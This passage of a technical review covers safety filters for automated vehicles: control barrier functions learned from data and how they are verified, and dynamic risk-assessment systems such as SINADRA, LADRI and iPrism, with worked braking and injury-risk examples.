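The formula for *h* has to include speed. If it used distance alone, *h* = *d*, the condition would only require *v* to be at most α*d*. The car could then hold 15 m/s until it was 15 metres away, but it needs 18.75 metres to stop from that speed. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, describe this failure for a car nearing a stopped vehicle. They explain that a condition covering only the next step allows full speed while the gap is large and requires braking only when the car can no longer stop in time.

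To address this, they predict how every vehicle would brake to a standstill along its route and use the smallest clearance along the way as the barrier function, which they constructed by hand. In 60 simulated runs on maps of a real roundabout and a real intersection, it prevented all collisions by driving software that crashed 1.39 times per kilometre without it. When they looked only one step ahead and changed nothing else, the software still crashed 0.61 times per kilometre. The proof that the method prevents collisions assumes that vehicles move exactly as the model predicts and that all of them broadcast their positions and routes without delay, which human-driven cars do not do.

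### The same car on a wet road

A formula that is correct on a dry road can be wrong in the rain. Suppose the wet road limits braking to 4 m/s², but the formula still uses *b* = 6. The car needs 28.1 metres to stop from 15 m/s, which is more than the formula predicts.

| | Filter's value (*b* = 6) | True value (*b* = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| *h* at 30 metres | 11.25 m | 1.9 m |
| Braking required at 30 metres | 1.5 m/s² | 3.5 m/s² |
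| *h* at 18.75 metres | 0 m | −9.4 m |

At 30 metres the car can still stop, but only if it brakes hard immediately, and the filter commands less than half the braking needed. If the planner keeps commanding constant speed, so that only the filter slows the car, the filter's braking command rises to 4 m/s² after about a second. By then the car is 15.8 metres from the obstacle and needs 17.7 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 4 m/s. If the car first detects the obstacle at 18.75 metres, it brakes as hard as the road allows from the start and still hits it at 8.7 m/s, or 31 km/h.

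The designer could set *b* to 4 permanently. The filter would then start to act at 43 metres instead of 34, in dry weather as well.

*h* can also drop below zero without warning, for example when another driver cuts in. The condition then requires *h* to rise, which pushes the car back towards safety if it has enough room and grip. Moon and colleagues add a second, failsafe boundary closer to the obstacle, with resistance that grows like a stiffening spring as the system approaches it. This distinguishes an uncomfortably small gap from a collision, while an ordinary barrier function treats them alike. But their introductory examples put no limit on acceleration, and limited acceleration is the car's main difficulty on the wet road.

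### Learning *h* from labelled states

A single obstacle straight ahead is among the simplest driving situations. Once the car can steer, its tyres can slide and pedestrians can change direction, nobody can write *h* as a one-line formula. Exact methods can compute it from a model of the vehicle, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables. With ten values per variable, three variables give 1,000 combinations and eleven give 100 billion. Sometimes people cannot define the states to avoid. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, give the example of tailgating, which most drivers recognise but would struggle to specify.

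The alternative is to train a neural network on many states labelled safe or unsafe. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism* (Tabbara and Sibai, 2025) describes the usual method. The network takes in a state and returns a number, *h*. Training penalizes the network for every safe state that gets a negative number, every unsafe state that gets a positive one, and every recorded safe move during which *h* falls faster than the condition allows. The last penalty requires a model of how the vehicle responds to commands, which a second network can learn from the same data if none is available.

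The learned barrier function depends heavily on what the labels "safe" and "unsafe" mean. The obvious geometric method labels a state unsafe only if the car overlaps an obstacle. It would therefore label a car travelling at 15 m/s ten metres from a wall as safe, even though the car cannot stop in time and may not be able to swerve.

Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, measured how often geometric labels mark a state as safe when the car can no longer avoid a crash. They simulated a small racing car and sampled 12,000 states around an obstacle. From each state they tried 22 emergency manoeuvres, such as braking at different strengths while steering in different directions, and labelled the state safe only if at least one manoeuvre kept the car clear for 1.5 seconds. Of the states that geometry marked safe, 2.6%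 failed this test. The share was 0.34% at speeds below 1 m/s and 4.37% above 4 m/s. So a barrier function trained on geometric labels makes these mistakes most often at high speed, where a crash does the most harm.

Trying a limited set of manoeuvres can label a safe state unsafe, because the car may have an escape outside the set. The method relabelled 6.53% of the geometrically safe states as unsafe with one manoeuvre and 2.61% with eighteen, and adding more made no difference. Any error in the model that predicts how the car will move, itself a neural network in this study, also affects the labels.

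The researchers then tested the learned filter on 200 simulated track layouts that they had not used for tuning. One comparison was with the planner alone. Another was with a hand-written barrier function based on a simplified model of the car, which ignores sliding tyres and delays in the motor:

| Speed | System | Finished | Crashed or left the track | Stalled or ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
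| 3.5 m/s | Planner alone | 172 | 1 | 27 |
| 3.5 m/s | With hand-written filter | 122 | 58 | 20 |
| 3.5 m/s | With learned filter | 166 | 0 | 34 |
| 4.0 m/s | Planner alone | 168 | 12 | 20 |
| 4.0 m/s | With hand-written filter | 55 | 70 | 75 |
| 4.0 m/s | With learned filter | 169 | 0 | 31 |

At 4.0 m/s the learned filter eliminated all 12 unsafe runs, but stalls rose from 20 to 31, so it mostly replaced crashes with stalls. At 3.5 m/s it prevented one unsafe run, but six fewer runs finished. The hand-written filter did poorly because its model of the vehicle was wrong, so its result doesn't show that learning a barrier function works better than writing one by hand from the right model.

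The researchers also tested conditions close to the wet road by lowering the simulated friction by 30%, without retraining anything, and running 16 layouts at 4.0 m/s. The planner alone was unsafe on seven layouts, and the filtered car on one. The filter may have coped because it left room for error by keeping *h* above a small positive margin and limiting sideways acceleration to 80% of the expected grip. Sixteen layouts are too few to be sure how large the benefit is. The filter also failed at 6 m/s on the original surface, where the front tyres lost their grip and it steered the car into the wall.

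### Learning from a mixture of good and bad driving

Driving recordings rarely come with a label of safe or unsafe for every moment. A collision is clearly unsafe and an uneventful trip is presumably safe, but the recording doesn't mark when, in the last second or two before a collision, the car could no longer avoid it.

*Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data* (Yu, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) leaves the unclear moments unlabelled at first. Once the network has learned from the clear cases, the method uses it to label the rest. A state is labelled safe if the car has a command that leads to another state with a positive *h*, provided that this next state resembles the training data. If the next state doesn't resemble the training data, the network's estimate of *h* there is unreliable, so the method labels the original state unsafe.

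Yu and colleagues also changed the training method by applying the condition only to the safest command available. The usual version requires every recorded safe command to satisfy the condition, but the definition of a barrier function requires only that *some* command does. The difference matters when people with different driving habits pass through the same state.

Their experiment was the only one of these to train a barrier function on physical driving. A person steered a wheeled robot around pedestrians by hand for 40 minutes, with about 15 minutes of successful driving and 25 of deliberate failures. In 30 test runs among moving pedestrians, the robot succeeded in 28 with the new method and 14 with a barrier function trained in the usual way. It succeeded in 24 and 26 with two standard robot navigation packages. The gap between 28 and 14 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap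 between 28 and 26 could easily be. All the new method's failures came from pedestrians who moved in ways that the training data did not include. The robot's top speed was 0.22 m/s, a fraction of walking pace, so stopping distance hardly mattered.

### Learning from what experts avoid

Deliberate failures are acceptable with a slow robot but not with a car. Learning *h* from good driving alone is difficult because good drivers provide no examples of unsafe states, and a state they never visited is not necessarily dangerous. If every driver in the data kept to the right-hand lane, treating unvisited states as unsafe would wrongly mark the left-hand lane as a hazard.

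Yang and Sibai compare two earlier ways around this problem. One treats the edge of the region that experts visited as unsafe. The other trains a network to imitate the expert, then treats a state as unsafe if the car reaches it by an action the expert would be unlikely to take. Both methods can label a safe state as unsafe just because it is unusual.

*Inverse constraint learning* uses an extra piece of information, namely what the driver would have done with no concern for safety. Suppose the goal lies directly behind an obstacle. A controller that cares only about reaching the goal drives straight at it, while the expert goes round. The place where the two part company reveals what the expert was avoiding. The method works in a loop:

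1. Simulate the car with the goal-seeking controller and the current version of the filter, which at first does nothing.
2. Train a network, the *constraint function*, to tell the simulated states from those the expert visited. States that only the simulated car visits score as forbidden.
3. Use the constraint function to label new simulated runs, and train *h* on the labels.
4. Repeat until the filtered car drives much like the expert.

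Yang and Sibai cite a proof that an ideal version of this method recovers every state from which a failure has become unavoidable, not just the obstacle itself, because a competent expert avoids those states too. Geometric labels miss the distinction between hitting an obstacle and no longer being able to avoid it.

They tested the method on four simulated tasks. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision, followed by the percentage that succeeded. The last column is for a barrier function trained with the correct labels, which is roughly the best that any of these methods could hope for:

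| Task | Edge of the experts' region | Inverse constraint learning | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0 / 10 | 0 / 81 | 0 / 86 |
| Inverted pendulum | 5 / 95 | 0.2 / 99.8 | 0.6 / 99.4 |
| Car at constant speed | 69 / 6 | 1.8 / 97.6 | 0.3 / 99.6 |
| Quadrotor drone | 75 / 0 | 17 / 77 | 1.5 / 98 |

The method based on unlikely actions also did badly with the drone, which collided in 66% of runs. Inverse constraint learning came close to the correct labels on three tasks but not on the drone task, which had the most variables. Part of the shortfall came from a shortcut taken to save computing time. Without the shortcut, the drone's collision rate fell to 9.3%, still about six times the rate with correct labels.

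The "experts" were computer controllers that already had a barrier function, so they left the direct route only to avoid the hazard that the method was meant to find. Human drivers also slow down for other reasons, such as looking for a house number or having a passenger who gets carsick. Yang and Sibai acknowledge that if experts deviate for reasons other than the hazard, the method will mark some safe states as forbidden. The car would then be too cautious, which is better than not being cautious enough, but it would not be much use if it avoided every street where an expert had slowed down.

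### How far this is from real accidents

None of these barrier functions learned from crash records:

| Work | Training data | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Vamsi and colleagues | Simulated states, labelled by simulated emergency manoeuvres | Simulation |
| Yang and Sibai | Simulated demonstrations by computer controllers | Simulation |
| Tabbara and Sibai | Simulated runs with labelled states | Simulation |
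| Yu and colleagues | Simulated runs, and 40 minutes of hand-driven robot | Simulation, and a robot at up to 0.22 m/s |

These barriers are therefore learned from driving data in a broad sense, and evidence that they work does not show that a system can learn from accidents. Crash records are poorly suited to this kind of training because a network needs the position and speed of everyone involved several times a second, along with each driver's commands, and a crash database seldom holds either. There are also too few crashes. If each of the 72 fatal crashes that engineers reconstructed in Chandler supplied five seconds of motion, the total would be six minutes, a quarter of the failure data that Yu and colleagues gathered for one slow robot.

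A designer could still combine the two by taking a reconstructed crash, stepping back through the seconds before impact, and simulating emergency manoeuvres from each moment, as Vamsi and colleagues did around their obstacle. The last moment from which a manoeuvre could avoid the crash would mark the boundary between safe and unsafe. Each crash would supply labelled states on both sides of that boundary, though the designer would still need data from ordinary driving in similar places to cover other states.

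### Why a learned *h* carries no guarantee

If a barrier function is exact, a theorem guarantees that a car that starts in a safe state and always obeys the condition stays in safe states. The theorem requires that in *every* safe state the car has some command that satisfies the condition, but training checks this only at the states in the data. The network interpolates between those states, and it may give a positive value to a state from which a crash is certain.

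A safety margin reduces such errors. When Vamsi and colleagues tested their network on unsafe states that were not in its training data, it scored 1.7% of them as safe. Requiring *h* to be at least 0.1 cut this to 0.076%, and requiring 0.2 cut it to zero. But even if a network makes no mistakes on 3,000 randomly chosen unsafe states, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.1%, at 95% confidence. This bound applies to driving only if the states on the road resemble the sample.

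The car often reaches states unlike those in the training data, partly because the filter changes the planner's commands and takes the car into states that the original drivers never visited. The network is least reliable where it has the least data, which is around rare and dangerous situations, since people avoid those. Tabbara and Sibai found a case in which a learned filter was worse than none. In a simulated swimming task with a speed limit, a violation score below 1 counted as safe. The average score over five controllers was 1.49 without a filter and 2.34 with an ordinary learned one.

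*Conservative training* lowers the value of *h* in states unlike those in the data. During training, the program tries random commands from each safe state in the data and reduces *h* in the states they lead to. The other penalties keep *h* high in familiar states, while it falls in unfamiliar ones. In the swimming task, this lowered the average score to 0.59. In a navigation task where the system saw only a small overhead image, a controller that imitated recorded driving collided in 36% of runs without a filter and reached its goal in 98%. With an ordinary learned filter, it collided in 6% and reached its goal in 68%. With a conservative filter, it never collided and reached its goal in 86%. In a simpler version of the task with plenty of data, both filters prevented all collisions, so conservative training added no benefit.

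Conservative training tends to keep the car away from unfamiliar situations, but Tabbara and Sibai state that it offers no formal guarantee. It also doesn't specify what the car should do if it ends up in such a situation anyway. The program that Yu and colleagues use returns an error when no command passes its checks. A slow robot can then stand still, but a car on a motorway needs another plan. Vamsi and colleagues avoid this problem by letting their filter relax the learned condition, with a penalty, when it cannot be met. Their filter always returns a command, but the command does not always satisfy the condition. The filter had to relax the condition more often when the simulated track was slippery.

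*Verification* aims to prove that the network satisfies the condition. A verifier checks a whole range of states at once rather than testing single states. For example, a range might include every speed from 14 to 15 m/s combined with every distance from 30 to 31 metres. The verifier calculates limits on what the network can output anywhere in that range. If even the worst value satisfies the condition, the entire range passes. If not, the verifier divides the range into smaller ones and tries again, until each one passes or it finds a state that fails. The engineers can add a failing state to the training data and start over. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) applies one way of calculating such limits to barrier functions, and *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial on using an existing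 verifier for control problems.

The number of variables again makes verification difficult, because each extra one multiplies the number of ranges to check. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) addresses this by doing part of the checking while the system runs. Another approach is to accept a statistical guarantee instead of a proof. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) combines a learned filter with a technique that widens or narrows an error margin as errors occur. Such techniques typically control the error rate over a long period, which is weaker than guaranteeing safety at the next junction.

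Even a complete proof applies only to the vehicle model the engineers gave the verifier. The formula *d* − *v*²/(2*b*) passes with *b* = 6 m/s², but the car on the wet road still hits the obstacle. To cover wet roads, the engineers would have to prove the condition for every braking rate the car might have, down to 4 m/s² or less. The car would then brake earlier on dry roads too, unless it could estimate its grip.

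## Assessing risk while driving, step by step

The car on the wet road hits the obstacle because its engineers decided before the journey how hard it could brake. With dynamic risk assessment, the vehicle estimates such things as it drives. It builds a picture of the scene, assesses the risk, chooses an action, and then repeats the process. Engineers still make choices in advance at every step, and those choices can matter as much as what the sensors detect.

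### The scene and what may happen next

A useful picture of the scene includes each object's position, with a margin of error, and the probability that it is, say, a cyclist rather than a signpost. It also marks the areas that the sensors can't reach. If the software stores only the objects it has detected, it treats the space behind a parked van as empty and estimates zero risk of a pedestrian stepping out from there.

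Schneider and colleagues describe several ways to measure how much to trust the car's perception. An *uncertainty wrapper* is software placed around a neural network to estimate how likely the network's output is to be wrong in the current conditions, such as fog. These estimates tend to be so high that the car would react too often, so some developers combine estimates from successive moments. Others compare incoming sensor data with the network's training data and treat a poor match as a warning.

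The simplest prediction is that every road user will keep their present speed and rate of turn. This takes little computing and is often good enough for predicting the next second or so. More elaborate methods give each road user several possible paths, each with a probability, or model how road users react to one another.

Wolf (2024), in *Ensuring Safe Autonomy*, gives an example in which the simple prediction is not enough. A car follows another on a motorway at a distance that is safe under its rules. The car in front swerves round a broken-down truck at the last moment, leaving the follower too little room to stop. A system that allowed for the swerve could have slowed down earlier, but only if its sensors had detected the truck or some sign of it, such as other cars changing lanes.

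### Estimating probability and severity

The simplest common measure of danger is *time to collision*, the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 5 m/s has 4 seconds. *Assessing and Explaining Collision Risk in Dynamic Environments for Autonomous Driving Safety* (Nahata, Omeiza and colleagues, 2021) points out that the measure works only for rear-end collisions and leaves out acceleration. If both cars are travelling at 15 m/s, 20 metres apart, the gap isn't closing and the time to collision is infinite. But if the front car then brakes at 6 m/s² and the one behind doesn't react, they collide 2.6 seconds later.

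Nahata and colleagues used an extended version that assumes constant acceleration and works in any direction. They added *looming*, which measures whether the other vehicle is filling more and more of the view from seven points on the car. This helps to distinguish a vehicle that will hit the car from one that will cross its path and clear it in time. They then trained decision trees on recorded driving to predict the risk 1, 3 and 5 seconds ahead. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, so engineers can see why it gave a high score and what would have lowered it. The weak point is how the risk they learned to predict was defined. In the simpler version, "high risk" meant that the other road user would be less than 10 metres away at that moment, which is also true of a car passing safely in the next lane.

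A probability model estimates how likely a collision is. It can do this by drawing 1,000 combinations of possible paths for everyone in the scene and counting how many end in a collision. If 30 do, the estimate is 3%. Unlike a time to collision, this figure can be weighed against severity. But it depends on the probability the engineers gave each path, and a collision with a probability of one in 100,000 will usually not appear in 1,000 draws.

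Severity depends mainly on the impact speed, the masses involved and how well protected each person is. Multiplying the average probability by the average severity can misstate the risk, because the two may be linked. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) warns against ignoring such links. In one of its examples, how well the system tracks other vehicles and how badly a collision injures people are statistically dependent, which increases the overall risk.

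Suppose a vehicle drives on dry roads 90% of the time and wet roads 10% of the time. On dry roads, the probability of a collision is 0.001 and its severity is 0.1. On wet roads, the probability is 0.01 and the severity is 0.4. Multiplying the average probability by the average severity gives a risk of about 0.00025. Calculating the risk separately for dry and wet roads and then taking the weighted average gives 0.00049, about twice as much, because collisions are both more likely and more severe on wet roads.

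### A pedestrian behind a van

A car is approaching a parked van on a city street, and a pedestrian may step out from behind the van when the car is 12 metres away. The car takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². At 30 km/h it stops in about 9 metres. At 50 km/h it covers 7 metres before the brakes act and hits the pedestrian at about 40 km/h.

An injury-risk curve converts impact speed into a chance of serious injury. The one used here is an illustration, with a 50% chance at an impact speed *v* of 50 km/h:

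chance of serious injury = 1 / (1 + e^((50 − *v*)/10))

The last two columns multiply that chance by the probability that a pedestrian steps out, first at 1 in 100,000 and then at 1 in 1,000.

| Speed | If a pedestrian steps out | Chance of serious injury | Serious injuries per million passes, at 1 in 100,000 | Serious injuries per million passes, at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | Car stops in time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
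| 40 km/h | Impact at 21 km/h | 5% | 0.5 | 50 |
| 50 km/h | Impact at 40 km/h | 26% | 2.6 | 260 |

A car that always took the least risky speed would choose 30 km/h in both cases, or stop. Suppose the designer instead accepts up to 10 serious injuries per million passes and lets the car take the fastest speed within that limit. The car then drives at 50 km/h at 1 in 100,000 and slows to 30 at 1 in 1,000. It switches from 50 to 40 at about 1 in 26,000 and from 40 to 30 at about 1 in 5,000.

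The car can measure its speed and its distance to the van very accurately, but it has to use the time of day, the type of street or a school on the map to guess how likely a pedestrian is to be there. The guess also affects the risk more than the speed does. Going from 40 to 50 km/h multiplies the risk by about five, while the two guesses differ by a factor of 100.

If the software can't tell which of the two probabilities is right and weights them equally, the average is about 1 in 2,000. At 40 km/h, that gives 25 serious injuries per million passes, which is over the limit, so the car slows to 30 km/h. This kind of uncertainty therefore favours caution, provided the software averages the probabilities instead of picking the likelier one.

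### Combining the outcomes and choosing

The *expected harm* of a manoeuvre is the sum of each possible outcome's severity multiplied by its probability. Some designers worry more about the worst outcomes and use *conditional value at risk*, the average harm in, for example, the worst 5% of cases. Suppose swerving has a 1% chance of a harm of 1, and braking has a 20% chance of a harm of 0.06. Swerving has the lower expected harm, at 0.010 against 0.012. But in the worst 5% of cases, the average harm is 0.20 for swerving and 0.06 for braking, so braking has the lower conditional value at risk.

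The second measure does not change the ranking in the van example, because when the harmful outcomes have a combined probability below 5%, the average harm over the worst 5% of cases is the expected harm multiplied by 20. A designer who wants the measure to pick out one-in-1,000 events has to average over the worst 0.1% of cases or fewer, where the estimates are least reliable.

A *chance constraint* caps the probability of something going wrong, such as coming too close to another car. *Proactive Emergency Collision Avoidance for Automated Driving in Highway Scenarios* (2025) presents a planner that minimises collision risk under such constraints. The planner also models how the tyres behave in hard manoeuvres, so that the car can follow the planned path. But a cap on probability alone treats a 1% chance of a scrape the same as a 1% chance of a head-on crash, so a planner has to account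 for severity separately.

Schneider and colleagues distinguish three ways to use the risk estimate. It can limit the planner's search for a path, check a path the planner has already chosen, or adjust settings such as the following distance. The last two are easier to add to an existing vehicle. The first gives the most freedom, because the planner can look for a better path instead of having its only path rejected.

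The car then carries out the first part of its plan and repeats the process. Cui, Jha and colleagues put the usual planning period at 0.1 to 0.3 seconds in *iPrism*. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 to 4.2 metres in that time, so the slower the risk estimate, the farther the car travels before it can update its plan.

### SINADRA: looking for the causes of behaviour

Fraunhofer IESE, a German software research institute, developed SINADRA (Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment) so that a car could anticipate what road users will do before they change speed or direction. For example, a driver approaching an amber light is likely to brake, and the amber light is visible before the driver's brake lights come on.

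The system uses a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of causes and effects with a table of probabilities for each effect. Suppose the table gives a 60% chance that the car in front brakes if the light is amber and 5% if it is green. If the camera software gives an 80% chance that the light is amber and 20% that it is green, the chance of braking is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 5% = 49%. The prediction reflects the uncertainty about the light, whereas a simple rule would treat the light as definitely amber. Engineers can also read the tables and correct a number that looks wrong.

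Reich, Wellstein and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Software Component to Perform Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment*, released the software and describe its four stages:

1. It identifies the type of situation.
2. The Bayesian network estimates what the other driver intends to do.
3. The software turns each intention into a spread of possible paths.
4. It calculates the risk from those paths.

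They demonstrated it in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, by estimating the risk that a vehicle in front would brake. This kind of demonstration shows that the stages work together, but it doesn't show that the car has fewer crashes.

*Stochastic MPC with Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment for Autonomous Driving* (2023) connects SINADRA to a planner with a chance constraint. If the car breaks the constraint, an emergency braking system takes over. The combination drove less cautiously without adding safety violations. The paper suggests that the manufacturer, or possibly the customer, could set how often the emergency system may have to step in. Leaving this to the customer would be odd, since a failed emergency stop could also hurt pedestrians, who had no say in the setting.

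The clearest figure for SINADRA comes from a warehouse project with Hitachi. Fraunhofer IESE predicted that its methods, including SINADRA, would cut the time mobile robots spend moving by 20% where people and robots travel in similar directions. This prediction supports the argument that risk assessment lets a machine drop some worst-case assumptions, but it concerns the efficiency of slow machines in a controlled building and provides no evidence about crashes on roads.

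*Enhancing Safety Standards in Automated Systems Using Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (2025) tested a related method on lane changes. It uses a dynamic Bayesian network, which updates its probabilities as it receives new measurements, here of positions, sideways speeds, distances and times to collision. The method reduced crashes more than conventional methods did, especially at high speed, and was competitive with them at low speed. Lane changes suit this approach because a car usually drifts sideways before it crosses the line, which provides an early warning that is missing when a pedestrian is hidden behind a van.

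### LADRI: learning a risk rating

LADRI, the Learning-based Dynamic Risk Indicator, learns from examples to rate risk. It predicts two ratings used in the car industry's standard hazard analysis: severity, from S0 to S3, and controllability (how hard the harm is to avoid), from C0 to C3. In both, 3 is the worst.

In *LADRI*, Patel and Liggesmeyer (2024) based the system on neural networks and tested it in two simulated scenarios. In one, the car accelerated by mistake behind a vehicle travelling at a steady 60 km/h. In the other, it braked for no reason with another vehicle behind it. They report that the ratings changed with the danger, but they give no accuracy figures. They also acknowledge that a neural network's ratings come without an explanation.

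The figures are in a longer work, Patel (2024), in *Learning-based Dynamic Risk Indicators (LADRI) for Risk Prediction in Automated Driving Systems*. The full version calculates eight features from the simulated sensor data, including time to collision, stopping distance, kinetic energy and the braking needed to avoid a crash. Patel trained four kinds of model on them, using a simulated motorway with one lead vehicle whose speed kept changing:

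| Model | Accuracy, severity | Accuracy, controllability |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Random forest | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Support vector machine | 99.4% | 99.1% |
| Neural network | 91.0% | 86.9% |

The neural network came last, and Patel chose the boosted trees for the detailed tests. But even a score of 99.9% is weak evidence that a model can judge real danger, because Patel set the correct answers with a table of thresholds. For example, a time to collision below 5 seconds always counts as S3, and a required braking rate above 5 m/s² always counts as C3. The models received the same quantities as inputs, so they only had to reproduce the table. Decision trees are good at this because they also work by applying thresholds.

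Another problem is that the table treats a larger minimum distance needed to avoid a crash as safer, although in Patel's formula this distance increases with speed. Two cars at 27 m/s, which need 119 metres between them, therefore fall in the safest band, while two cars at 5 m/s, which need 16 metres, fall in a more dangerous one. Patel discusses the results as if the figure were the distance the car actually has, so the simulation may have used something different from the printed formula. Anyone reusing the method should check this first.

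Patel then tested the boosted trees on new simulated events: unintended acceleration, emergency braking by the vehicle in front, and vehicles moving into or out of the lane. The ratings mostly matched the table. But when the vehicle in front braked hard at 27 m/s, the model was late in predicting C3, the worst controllability rating. When the vehicle in front left the lane, severity fell to S0 but controllability went to C3, even though the road ahead had just cleared. Patel suggests the car may have been adjusting to the new situation or reacting to something else. A flaw in the labels would also explain that rating.

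### iPrism: measuring the ways out

Cui and colleagues based iPrism on the habit experienced drivers have of keeping track of escape routes. An escape route is any path the car could take over the next few seconds without hitting anything. The system calculates how much room for such paths the car would have on an empty road, then how much it has with the other vehicles present:

risk score = (room on an empty road − room with the others) / room on an empty road

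If other vehicles reduce the room from 200 units to 50, the score is 0.75. The score ranges from 0, when they take away no room, to 1, when the car has no way out. The software can also remove one vehicle at a time from the calculation to find which matters most, and it may not be the nearest. In one recorded scene, an oversized vehicle that partly blocked the car's lane scored 0.69, although it and the car were not on course to collide.

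A separate controller can override the ordinary driving software to brake or accelerate. It learned when to do this by trial and error in simulation. Training rewarded it for a low risk score and for progress towards the destination, and penalised it each time it intervened.

The researchers built 4,810 dangerous scenes in CARLA from five types of crash in the US pre-crash list. The ordinary driving software avoided a collision in all 810 scenes of one type, where two vehicles crash ahead of it. The other four types had 1,000 scenes each:

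| Type of scene | Collisions without iPrism | Avoided with iPrism | Avoided by braking on time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle comes from behind and cuts in | 519 | 252 (49%) | 0 |
| Vehicle ahead cuts in | 170 | 167 (98%) | 0 |
| Vehicle ahead slows to a stop | 118 | 103 (87%) | 108 (92%) |
| Vehicle hits the car from behind | 770 | 282 (37%) | Not reported |

Cui and colleagues report that iPrism avoided an average of 67.8% of collisions, compared with 30.7% for braking based on time to collision. They averaged the percentages for each type of scene, using four types for iPrism but three for braking. Counting collisions across the same three types gives 65% for iPrism and 13% for braking, a larger lead than in the published averages. Across all four types, iPrism avoided 51% of the collisions.

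Much of this was due to the risk score itself. When the researchers trained the same controller without the score, it avoided only 3 of the 519 collisions with vehicles from behind and 3 of the 170 with vehicles ahead that cut in. It did nearly as well as the full system when the vehicle ahead slowed down, a case in which time to collision was also enough. So measuring escape routes helps mainly when the danger comes from the side.

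The controller also worked with driving software it had not trained with, avoiding 61% to 86% of that software's collisions in the first three types of scene. It helped much less in an unfamiliar setting, a roundabout with vehicles cutting in, where collisions fell from 84.3% of scenes to 68.6%.

The claim about early warning is weaker. The score gave an average of 3.69 seconds' notice before a crash, against 0.83 seconds for time to collision. But the researchers calculated the score from the paths the other vehicles actually took, which a car cannot measure in advance, and counted any score above zero as a warning. In a set of ordinary recorded drives, the median score for all road users together was 0.09, so an alarm triggered by any score above zero would have been on at least half the time.

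Calculating the score took 0.61 seconds on average, which is longer than the planning period. The trained controller avoids this delay because it works directly from camera images and needs only 0.012 seconds. It has learned what to do in scenes that resemble its training, but it does not calculate risk on the road, so an engineer who reads the log afterwards will find a braking command without a risk estimate to explain it. Cui and colleagues also leave out weather, hidden areas and faulty sensors, so iPrism as tested would not respond to the pedestrian behind the van.

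### A planner that shares out the risk

The three systems above mostly estimate danger to the vehicle. *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2023) describes a planner that calculates a separate risk for each person a path could affect. For each possible path, the planner multiplies the probability of a collision by the harm the collision would cause, which it estimates with a model fitted to accident data. This is one of the few risk assessments that use accident records directly.

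The planner then scores each path on five principles: keep the total risk low, give priority to whoever is worst off, treat people equally, take account of who is responsible for the danger, and stay below a maximum acceptable risk. These principles can conflict. Suppose one path gives a cyclist a risk of 0.03 and the passenger none, while another gives each of them 0.02. The first path has the lower total risk, but the second is more equal and better for the worst-off person. The car's choice depends on how its designers weighted the principles.

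The researchers tested the effects of the principles in 2,000 simulated scenarios and published the code, so others can change the weights and see what happens. Simulation works well for this, but it can't show whether the risk estimates are right. Because accident records leave out many minor collisions, a harm model fitted to them will tend to overestimate harm at low speeds. The car could then go too far to avoid a gentle bump, for example by swerving towards a greater danger.

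### When the picture or the prediction is wrong

If perception misses an object, the risk estimate can be wrong even when the calculation is correct. In the logs, the object first appears at close range although the sensors had a clear view of it earlier, and the estimated risk jumps from almost nothing to almost certain from one cycle to the next. Testers can look for this by running recordings backwards from the moment of detection. Patel describes an earlier neural network that rated risk from stereo camera images and was right 73% of the time. Its developers traced many of the errors to dangers outside the camera's view.

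Schneider and colleagues propose that the car treat uncertain perception as higher risk and keep larger margins. This works when the software makes a doubtful detection, such as a shape that may be a pedestrian, but less well when it misses the object entirely. Wolf, who favours dynamic risk management, concedes that its decisions still depend on uncertain perception. Supporters can fairly answer that a fixed barrier needs the same sensors, and they also keep simple safety functions underneath the risk assessment. In Schneider and colleagues' design, safety ultimately depends on those functions, partly because nobody yet knows how to make AI-based risk models as dependable as conventional safety software.

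Wrong predictions are easier to find, because engineers can compare where the software expected each road user to be with where that road user actually was a few seconds later. Every trip provides thousands of these comparisons without a crash. The average error can be misleading, because most road users keep the same speed and direction. A program that always predicts this will score well but be wrong about every driver who suddenly cuts in. It is better to measure the error separately for the moments when somebody changed speed or direction.

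The usual defence is that the car makes a new prediction several times a second, so errors don't last. This works well for a vehicle drifting slowly across a lane. In the van example, however, the first useful information arrives when the pedestrian is 12 metres away, and at 50 km/h the car can't stop in time however often it recalculates. SINADRA's approach would be to slow the car down earlier because of the school or the time of day, but that would depend on getting the probabilities right.

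### When the probabilities are wrong or add up

Probabilities are *calibrated* if events happen as often as predicted. When the software estimates a 1% chance of a near miss, one should follow about 1% of the time. If one follows 5% of the time, the estimates are five times too low. Engineers can check this by grouping logged estimates of similar size and counting how often a near miss followed.

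A risk estimate can rank situations correctly and still misstate how likely a collision is. In simulated driving, *ReSonAte* (2021) found a strong correlation between its estimated likelihood of collision and the collisions that occurred, but estimates can correlate strongly with actual collisions even if they are all ten times too low. The iPrism score isn't a probability. It exceeded 0.93 in about 1% of ordinary recorded moments, which doesn't mean that a crash was 93% likely in those moments.

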